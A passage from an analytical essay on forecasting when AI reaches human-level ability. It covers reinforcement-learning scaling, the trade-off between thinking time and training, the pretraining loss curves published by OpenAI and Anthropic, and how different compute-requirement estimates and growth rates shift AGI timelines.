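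The curve predicted real training runs well. When fitted to the first 50,000 hours of chip time for a model with 8 billion parameters, it closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. But the ceiling depended on the training method. Doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. A flattening curve may therefore show the limit of one training method, which a different method could raise.

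Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derived both the straight line and the S-curve as local approximations from a simplified model of training. Their fitted curves predicted later performance better for some training data and subjects than for others, which is a reason for caution about extending a line from one mathematics exam over six orders of magnitude.

Lewis's objection that the steps on METR's scale aren't equal units of ability also applies to exam scores. A small improvement can raise a model's score from 20% to 80% if all the problems are equally hard, but not if their difficulty varies widely. The two slopes in the o1 charts can still be compared, since both use the same exam. But the objection weakens the conversion into GPT-sized steps, which assumes that an exchange rate between thinking and training holds across very different tasks. Epoch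 AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they previously couldn't do with any amount of thinking, and for those tasks there is no exchange rate.

### Longer thinking or better training

Ord had tried to separate the two sources of improvement two weeks before the essay on slopes, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model he assumed it was built from. He estimated how much better the new model did when both generated the same number of tokens, then attributed the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

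| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Two Epoch AI researchers had estimated that reinforcement learning and thinking time each contributed about half of the improvement. They compared the old model with the new one when its thinking was switched off, but the new model still wrote about twice as much, so Ord corrected for that. However, his shares come from a single pair of early models. They also separate gains that the two factors produced together, because reinforcement learning taught the model to make use of reasoning up to 30 times as long.

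Later models show large gains that longer thinking can't explain. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. At Ord's exchange rate, achieving that saving through reinforcement learning alone would have required about 74 times as much of it within eight months. Better algorithms, better training tasks or a stronger pretrained model probably account for much of the saving.

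The cost of reaching the score fell about threefold, less than the number of tokens did, because GPT-5.2 costs more per token. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given score generally falls fivefold to tenfold each year. At that pace, the price of an answer that needs 1,000 times as much thinking would return to its original level in three to just over four years. The trend may overstate how capable small models are, since they tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. It also tracks the cost of a fixed score, whereas much of the progress at the frontier came from more expensive models, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025).

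In January 2026, 80,000 Hours host Rob Wiblin suggested that more than half of the gains of 2025 might have come from longer thinking, and that AI was on course to cost more than the people it would replace. He partly withdrew this in July because of an analysis of METR's tasks by Redwood Research, an AI safety group. As models took on longer tasks, the cost of successfully completing one stayed at about 3% of what a person would cost. Models were writing hundreds or thousands of times as much reasoning as several years earlier, mainly because the tasks were longer, and longer tasks also cost more when people do them.

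The analysis addresses the worry about cost better than the question of where the gains came from, since longer thinking could be affordable and still account for most of the improvement. The 3% also covers only successful attempts. If a model succeeds half the time and its failures cost as much as its successes, the figure doubles to 6%, before counting the work of checking which attempts succeeded.

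Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two open models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, then let the original and trained versions attempt each test problem up to 1,024 times. Most often, the trained version did better on a single attempt, but the original solved more problems when given all 1,024. In those cases, reinforcement learning had made the model more likely to use a good approach it already had, which reduces the number of attempts it needs but doesn't expand the range of problems it can solve.

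There were exceptions. On a planning puzzle that the 14-billion-parameter model rarely solved, training raised its success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. Across 240 questions, that model used fewer distinct strategies after training, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. It is unknown whether this holds for frontier models, which train on far more tasks with far more compute.

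### Learning on the job

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, questioned whether reinforcement learning was giving models the right kind of ability. Laboratories were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use, because they can learn on the job. Patel argued that if models will soon learn the same way, this work is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

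His example was a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner said a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thought this missed the point because a human worker doesn't need a new training programme for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, and most jobs contain many such small tasks. He accepted that teaching models common tools once is efficient. But he found it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability, and he expected human-level learning on the job to be another five to ten years away.

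The dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because a company that expects models to learn for themselves in three years can still profit from teaching them Excel now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different answer in an interview Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He said the purpose of the environments is to make skills generalise. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and did much better. Amodei expected the same improvement as reinforcement learning spread from mathematics contests to many kinds of task, and said Anthropic saw scores rise with the logarithm of training across a wide variety of them.

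Amodei also thought models might not need to learn on the job the way humans do. A model can read a million tokens at once, which he compared to days or weeks of human learning, and a coding agent can absorb a codebase that a new employee would take months to understand. Patel replied that software is unusual because the code records so much of what a newcomer needs to know. His video editors learn his tastes and his audience's over many months, and he had found no comparable way to improve a model. Amodei saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

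A reader replying to Patel's essay proposed that a large group of AI agents could learn quickly even if each one learned slowly. The agents might need 1,000 times as much experience as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it in parallel and train their successors on it. The reader conceded that this fails for skills such as winning a war, which nobody can practise in 1,000 places at once.

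Developments in software since then have supported Patel's critics. 80,000 Hours notes that coding agents became good enough for substantial projects at the end of 2025 without any visible progress on continual learning. The evidence on generalisation is mixed. When Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other subjects one got better and the other got worse. Amodei could answer that training on mathematics alone is as narrow as GPT-1's training on fiction. 80,000 Hours still counts the size of these spillovers among the main unknowns in forecasting AGI. If they are small, the compute needed for reinforcement learning grows with the number of jobs a system must do.

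### A calculation with three budgets

A forecast that counts only total training compute can badly misjudge progress when the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning changes. Ord estimated that the compute used for reinforcement learning had grown about a million-fold by October 2025, while at most doubling total training compute. By his exchange rates, that growth was worth a full GPT-sized step. Treating all compute as pretraining would have put the gain at no more than 0.15 of a step.

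His rates can be combined into one rough formula, if the three gains simply add up:

GPT-sized steps = log₁₀(p) ÷ 2 + log₁₀(r) ÷ 6 + log₁₀(t) ÷ 3

Here p, r and t are the factors by which pretraining, reinforcement learning and thinking per task increase. The table starts from Grok 4, with its training compute split equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and raises the total to the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI expected to be feasible by 2030. The last column assumes that reinforcement learning is as efficient as thinking, so its term is divided by 3 instead of 6.

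| Use of the added compute | Steps at Ord's rates | Steps with more efficient reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| All on reinforcement learning (800-fold) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| All on pretraining (800-fold) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both equally (400-fold each) | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Both equally, with ten times more thinking | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Pretraining contributes most in the mixed cases, so much of Ord's pessimism depends on his view that pretraining had stalled. Commenters on the forum version of his essay disputed this. One pointed out that GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, scored ten times as high on a software benchmark. Ord answered that loss was probably still falling on trend but with smaller practical gains, because models had already been trained on most books and more Reddit comments would add little. Newer evidence favours the commenters. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's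 Mythos, which reportedly has about five times as many parameters as its predecessor, delivered six months' worth of progress in three months.

The budgets also affect each other, which the formula ignores. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, notes that in experiments by Khatri and colleagues a larger model matched a smaller one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning. More pretraining can therefore reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed, and reinforcement learning in turn makes long reasoning worth the compute.

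With three budgets, different combinations could reach the required scale, and the cheapest depends on how often people will use the system. A model that costs 3% as much as a person could think about 30 times longer before it cost the same, which is worth half a GPT-sized step under the formula. A developer who wants to show once that a machine can do a job could pay for thousands of times more thinking. To replace workers at scale, the developer would have to move most of that cost back into training or wait for the price of thinking to fall.

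## What the laboratories' published loss curves show

Estimates based on scaling laws predict loss, but until late 2026 outsiders had almost no loss figures for frontier models to compare with the predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), included the company's internal measurements back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that none would cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later.

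### OpenAI's measurements

The data cover 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that OpenAI tested all of them on the same text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training data. (Ajeya Cotra also wrote the biological anchors report.) The figures are for base models, which have been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning. They can't be compared with the losses of about 2 that the 2022 formula gives for GPT-3 and Chinchilla, because those are for general text, and code is easier to predict.

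A loss of 0.91 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct tokens is e^−0.91, or 40%. Loss also measures compression, since a better predictor can be used to store the same text in fewer bits. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists Pachocki's main figures. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives more exact values for some models.

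| Model | Loss | Mean probability of the correct token | Bits to store 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 1,430 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1,310 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 1,300 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 1,260 |
| Model that began producing major new mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 1,100 |
| Next threshold, according to Pachocki | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | 980–1,010 |

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The range comes from extrapolating recent progress, so it isn't a calculation of what AGI requires.

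Most of the decline happened in two periods. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely moved for almost three years, except in the larger GPT-4.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4. The decline resumed with GPT-5.3, and the loss had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal model has an even lower loss.

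### How long the next step would take

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

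The table shows how long it would take to get from 0.76 to different parts of Pachocki's range. The middle rows multiply the old rate by four and by ten.

| Yearly fall in loss | To 0.70 | To 0.69 | To 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (old rate) | 2.7 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.088 (four times the old rate) | 8 months | 10 months | 11 months |
| 0.22 (ten times the old rate) | 3 months | 4 months | 4 months |
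| 0.156 (new rate) | 5 months | 5 months | 6 months |

A fall of 0.07 therefore takes about five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one. Lowering the starting value by 0.01 saves about three weeks at the new rate and five and a half months at the old one.

A scaling law, however, predicts a curve that flattens rather than a straight line. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the absolute fall gets smaller. The size of the next fall depends on the floor, the loss that no model could get below, and nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's codebase. The next table shows results for several assumed floors, using the exponent of 0.178 from the refitted scaling law of 2024. That exponent comes from general text and may be different for code. The last column assumes that effective compute grows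 15-fold a year, from fivefold growth in physical compute and threefold gains from algorithms.

| Assumed floor | Increase in effective compute from 0.91 to 0.76 | Further increase needed to reach 0.69 | Time for the further increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 7-fold | 3-fold | 5 months |
| 0.50 | 13-fold | 6-fold | 8 months |
| 0.60 | 41-fold | 25-fold | 14 months |
| 0.65 | 125-fold | 290-fold | 25 months |

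If the floor is 0.40, the scaling law and the straight line both give five months for this step. If the floor is 0.65, the scaling law gives two years, and if it is above 0.69, no amount of compute is enough. The published losses for OpenAI's models are all above these floors, so they do not yet show which case applies.

The first column of results also helps explain the long standstill. Growth of 15-fold a year would have raised effective compute about 20,000-fold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026. The floor would have to be about 0.73 for such an increase to lower the loss only from 0.91 to 0.76, and that would put Pachocki's range out of reach. More likely, OpenAI's effective pretraining compute grew much more slowly than the industry trend. In that case, 2023 to 2025 was the unusual period, and part of the fall in 2026 came from OpenAI catching up with the trend.

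### Why the decline sped up

A commenter on the forum LessWrong reached a similar view from OpenAI's public history. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed Spud by five or six months, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix the problems with pretraining, apply the accumulated improvements and train on more of the newly available hardware. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation.

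These causes would affect future losses differently. A backlog of improvements can lower the loss only once, while runs can keep getting larger until money or chips run short. The steep line after February 2026 could therefore be a short catch-up, in which case a straight-line forecast would predict too large a fall in loss.

AI-assisted research could last longer, since better models would help to produce still better ones. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an interview in which Pachocki describes this happening at OpenAI. He says that AI doesn't yet drive a research programme or supply the top-level ideas, but that it helps turn an idea into something that works by suggesting things the researchers had not thought of. He thinks the coming months could bring a series of breakthroughs in pretraining.

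The timing makes AI assistance a poor explanation for the start of the acceleration. A model released in February or March 2026 relied on research and training from the preceding months, and even in March OpenAI's agents were only half as successful at research tasks as they were by October. AI assistance could therefore have contributed more to the later models on the steeper line than to the first ones.

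The acceleration could also be partly an artefact of measurement, as Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of test text, but this is a limited problem because every model reads the same text and its peculiarities affect them all. A change in the training data is harder to rule out. If recent models trained on a larger share of code, their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on other text, and the curve would exaggerate their general improvement.

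A change in how models divide text could have caused a different error. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token carries more information and the loss per token rises. Without a correction, this would make progress after GPT-4 look smaller than it was. It can't explain a steep fall in loss among models that all use the same tokenizer.

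Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. That chart would distinguish between most of these explanations. If the 2026 models lie further along the old curve, larger training runs caused the fall in loss. If their loss is lower than the old curve predicts for their compute, better algorithms or different data must have contributed.

### Anthropic's curve and the compute behind Claude

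*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) is Anthropic's reply, written by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study. It shows a loss that also falls over time, but with a less pronounced break. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This difference may come partly from the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept declining while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

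This comparison suggests that a backlog was the main cause of OpenAI's sharp break. Researchers at both companies had AI assistants, but only OpenAI had two years of stalled pretraining to make up for. AI assistance could still account for a smaller acceleration at both companies, and METR thinks it has sped up Anthropic's progress.

Kaplan also gave a rare figure for training compute, saying that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. Public estimates have typically been too high. These models used less than a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, which was released a year earlier, and less than five times as much as GPT-4. If compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's level, they would have used about 200 times as much by the middle of 2026.

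According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has contributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. That supports the forecasters who thought Cotra had underestimated algorithms. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute describes the largest known run by any developer, which may not have produced the most capable model. Extending Claude's recent improvement is not enough to predict what a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would achieve, because much of that improvement happened without a comparable increase in compute.

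Compute is still important despite these figures. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the compute total for a finished model doesn't include the compute used in earlier experiments.

The two companies' losses can't be compared, because each company measures its models on its own code, and some code is more predictable than other code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token without making the model any better. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 760 on the same file. If one model's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.61. The second figure is below the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes removes this difference, but the models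 would still have to be tested on the same text. Without both changes, only the slopes of the two curves are informative, and even those depend partly on the text.

### From loss to ability

Before reasoning models, researchers had good evidence that a model's loss predicts its ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, and on some tasks they did better than guessing only once their loss fell below a certain threshold. This explained why an ability could seem to appear suddenly while the loss fell smoothly.

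OpenAI's figures show how far reinforcement learning has weakened that relation. oaoage sets the losses of four models beside their scores on a capability index:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points but have almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured the base model's loss before that training, so the figure excludes what the training added and any benefit from reasoning at length before answering. GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting code, yet it scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

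Pretraining still matters alongside reinforcement learning. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had o1's kind of reinforcement learning, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of pretraining. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. If that ratio held, the new rate of loss reduction, 0.156 a year, would add 56 points a year from pretraining alone. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier is actually advancing by 16.6 points a year.

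Ability has risen far more slowly than this calculation implies. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching acceleration. The loss also failed to track ability in 2024 and 2025, when ability rose quickly while the loss stayed flat.

METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, so benchmark scores can rise even if the base model hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this skill up to 2025 and mainly in prediction since then. This remains a hypothesis, which METR published in a provisional research note.

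One of Epoch AI's measures, based on WeirdML V2, fits this hypothesis. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Progress on it did not speed up when reasoning models arrived, although progress on three broader measures did. This may be entirely because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. If METR is right, though, progress on tests like this should have sped up in 2026, along with improvement in the loss.

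In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the writer nostalgebraist says that the yearly gain in OpenAI's capability scores roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. If so, Anthropic's acceleration would be weaker evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

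The best attempt to measure the two influences together used open models, whose base versions anyone can test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), collected 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula of this kind:

capability score = a − b × loss + 6.9 × years

Here a and b are fitted constants, and the loss is adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, those released a year later score 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of their progress (confidence interval 35% to 75%) came from changes the loss doesn't measure.

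Ivanov got nearly the same result with losses measured on code, web text and a mixture of other data, which for this purpose partly answers the worry about testing only on code. But the sample is only 19 models, and the leading closed models may differ from them because their developers can spend far more on reinforcement learning. The share could also change if pretraining slowed and developers moved their effort to other methods.

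If later training and longer thinking add 6.9 points a year at the same loss, a model can reach a given score with a higher loss each year. A scaling-law forecast that takes its required loss from one year's models will therefore overestimate the compute that later developers need.

The mathematical results at a loss of 0.76 support the same conclusion about the Direct Approach, which requires a model whose writing people can't tell from a human's. OpenAI expects losses as low as 0.68. If that is right, the floor is no higher than 0.68, and the reducible loss at 0.76 is at least 0.08. By the Direct Approach's formula, an ideal judge would identify that model within about 22 tokens, and a person who needs 53 times as much text would identify it within about 1,200. The model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics long before its predictions came close to matching human code.

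A high loss can also be misleading. Kaplan warns that a laboratory with a reason to make its loss look worse could do so without weakening the finished model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model.

Benchmark scores are hard to predict partly because of how benchmarks grade answers. A model that gives the right option in a multiple-choice question 30% probability, and each of the others less, answers correctly. A better-trained model might give the right option 40% but a wrong one 45%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong. Such reversals even out over many questions, but they make the score on a single benchmark harder to predict than the loss.

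Forecasters can avoid this step by predicting scores directly from compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) shows that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. This method predicted the results of larger runs better than the previous approach. It still needs benchmarks that represent the work in question, and a change in reinforcement learning would require a new fit.

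Loss is still useful. Kaplan considers it a far better measure of capability than total training compute, and developers use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The loss at which models produce new mathematics, 0.76, became known only after a model had produced some, and there is no corresponding figure for matching an above-average employee.

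## Which assumptions decide the answer

Nobody knows how much training compute it would take to match an above-average employee, so every estimate relies on an assumed amount. The estimates also use different definitions of AGI and assume algorithms from different years.

### The estimates side by side

The table compares five of them. Aschenbrenner never stated a requirement, so his row uses GPT-4's training compute (about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) plus his best guess of five further orders of magnitude.

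| Estimate | What counts as AGI | Required FLOP | Algorithms of | Kind of figure | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | A model whose copies speed up economic growth about tenfold | 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, middle 3 × 10³⁴ | 2020 | Best guess, with evolution as a rough ceiling | Length of experience behind each data point |
| Barak, 2022 | An above-average employee in many remote jobs | 1.2 × 10²⁸ to 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 2022 | Very rough guess | Number of parameters |
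| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023 | Scientific papers that readers can't tell from a person's | 10³⁵ | 2022 | Upper bound | Length of the text and sharpness of the judge |
| Davidson, 2023 | Almost every cognitive task, at a professional's level | 10³⁶ | 2020 | Best guess | Gap between partial and full automation |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The full job of an AI researcher or engineer | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2022 | Best guess | Conversion of compute into ability |

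Cotra and Davidson assumed 2020 algorithms, so their requirements are larger than they would be with 2022 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, two years of progress would divide each requirement by nine. Davidson's 10³⁶ would become 1.1 × 10³⁵, almost exactly Barnett and Besiroglu's figure, and Cotra's middle value would become 3.3 × 10³³.

The match between Davidson's figure and Barnett and Besiroglu's means little, because his is a best guess and theirs is an upper bound. Epoch AI's own adjustment for inefficient imitation lowers that bound to about 10³² FLOP. The Skeptic in Patel's *Will scaling work?* treats 10³⁵ FLOP as the amount AGI will need rather than as an upper bound, which makes the remaining gap look about three orders of magnitude larger than Epoch AI's adjusted figure implies.

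Definitions can matter even more. The forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* reports a survey that asked about two milestones that sound nearly the same. The median researcher gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (roughly, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) by 2047, but of full automation of labour only by 2116, 69 years later.

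Cotra's range is the widest, and most of it comes from one input, the horizon. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* reduces her calculation to the rule that training takes H × 10³⁰ FLOP, where H is the horizon in seconds. A horizon of one second gives 10³⁰ FLOP, close to the figures for Barak's larger model and for Aschenbrenner. A horizon of one day gives about 10³⁵.

Critics disagree about which input made Cotra's forecast wrong. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander calls her premises "impressively correct" and says her date was about twenty years too late because of the growth rate. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part of such a forecast is estimating the compute that AGI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong.

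### From a 2026 model to three requirements

Take a model trained in 2026 with 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the ceiling that Anthropic has given for most of its models that year. To compare it with a requirement stated in 2022 terms, multiply its compute by four years of algorithmic progress:

- at threefold a year: 10²⁶ × 3⁴ = 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP
- at sixfold a year: 10²⁶ × 6⁴ = 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP
- at tenfold a year: 10²⁶ × 10⁴ = 10³⁰ FLOP

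The same model can therefore fall short of a requirement of 10³⁰ by a factor of more than 100, or already meet it. Published estimates support the threefold and sixfold rates, while the tenfold rate is a deliberately high case.

The next table shows how many years after December 2026 the largest training run would reach each requirement if physical compute grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, or 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have recently. Both cases assume that algorithms keep improving at the rate used for the conversion.

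| Algorithms, yearly gain | Physical compute, yearly growth | To 10³⁰ | To 10³⁵ | To 10⁴¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 1.8 | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.4 | 8.1 | 15.0 |
| 6-fold | 5-fold | 0.6 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 6-fold | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 0 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 0 | 3.6 | 7.9 |

If algorithmic efficiency triples and compute grows fivefold each year, effective compute increases tenfold about every ten months. Raising the compute requirement 100,000-fold, from 10³⁰ to 10³⁵, therefore adds only 4.2 years, and raising it by another factor of a million adds 5.1 more.

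The assumed rate of algorithmic progress affects both how far developers have come since 2022 and how fast they will advance from here. If AGI requires 10³⁵ FLOP, assuming tenfold progress a year instead of threefold brings the date forward by 1.8 years because of the higher starting point and another 1.3 because of faster growth. In the threefold case, starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁶ brings it forward by about seven months.

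The zeros in the table can be checked against current systems. If algorithms had improved tenfold a year, models trained in 2026 would already have the effective compute that Barak's larger model and Aschenbrenner's automated researcher require. But the automated researcher doesn't exist, and nobody has shown that current systems can replace an above-average employee in many industries. So either the tenfold rate is too high, or 10³⁰ FLOP is too low, or those jobs require something that more effective compute doesn't supply.

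### When growth slows after 2030

Constant growth is the most doubtful assumption in the table. 80,000 Hours expects training compute to grow more slowly from about 2030, when developers can no longer keep increasing their share of the world's chips and memory.

Suppose physical compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2030 and only 1.4-fold a year after that. The slower rate is what better chips alone would provide on a fixed budget. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute still grows 4.2-fold a year. But algorithmic progress may itself depend on larger runs and more experiments. If it slows in the same proportion as compute, algorithms improve only 1.26-fold a year and effective compute grows less than twofold a year.

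| Required FLOP | Steady growth | Only compute slows | Compute and algorithms both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 10³⁵ | End of 2032 | 2034 | 2040 |
| 10⁴¹ | Early 2038 | 2044 | 2065 |

The slowdown makes no difference if the requirement is 10³⁰, because developers would reach it before the slowdown began. If the requirement is 10³⁵, the delay is nearly two years if only compute slows and almost eight if both slow. For 10⁴¹, the delays are 6 and 27 years.

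Alexander and his critic are therefore both partly right. An error in the requirement changes the date little while growth is fast, but much more after progress in both compute and algorithms slows, because each order of magnitude then takes four years instead of ten months. The dates for 10³⁰ and 10⁴¹ are nine years apart under steady growth and 36 years apart if both slow down. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) says that most current forecasts of AGI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and different combinations of these inputs can produce almost any date in that range.

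### A steady chance for each order of magnitude

A forecaster who doesn't trust any single estimate of the compute requirement can spread the probability over a range. In March 2026 Paul Christiano, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, wrote that there were no longer strong quantitative signs against transformative AI coming soon, and that forecasters were "flying blind". Such a forecaster might think the requirement lies between 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, in 2022 terms, and have no reason to prefer one part of the range.

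The range covers 13 orders of magnitude, so each has a probability of 1 ÷ 13, or 7.7%. The chance that AGI arrives during a period is then

chance = orders of magnitude crossed ÷ 13

If algorithms improve threefold and compute grows fivefold each year, developers cross 1.18 orders of magnitude of the range a year, which gives a 9% chance of AGI each year. By the end of 2030 they would have crossed 4.6 orders of magnitude, for a total chance of 35%. If only compute growth then slowed, the yearly chance would fall to about 5%. If algorithmic progress slowed as well, it would fall to 2%. Aschenbrenner argues for AGI this decade in the same way.

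These percentages are estimates as of today. If 2030 ended without AGI, the forecaster would rule out the lower part of the range and spread all the probability over the remaining 8.4 orders of magnitude, giving each a 12% chance. So failure so far doesn't make the next order of magnitude less promising, as long as the forecaster is still sure that the requirement is somewhere in the range.

The result depends heavily on where the forecaster chooses to end the range, so even an even spread of probability is not a neutral expression of ignorance. If the forecaster treated Epoch AI's 10³⁵ as a firm ceiling, the probability would be spread over only seven orders of magnitude, and the chance by the end of 2030 would be 66% instead of 35%.

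### The chance that no amount of scale is enough

All these sums assume that some requirement exists and that a larger system of the present kind would meet it. Cotra gave a 10% probability to a requirement above the evolution anchor, but most of the other estimates make no such allowance. A forecaster can include one by multiplying:

chance of AGI by a date = (1 − q) × chance that the run is large enough

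Here q is the probability that no run would be large enough. If q is 30%, the 35% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 falls to 25%.

q should rise with each order of magnitude that passes without AGI, unlike the required scale. In this example, reaching the end of 2030 without AGI would raise q from 30% to 40%. Someone who believes in scaling can keep expecting success at the next order of magnitude only if they started with a very low q.

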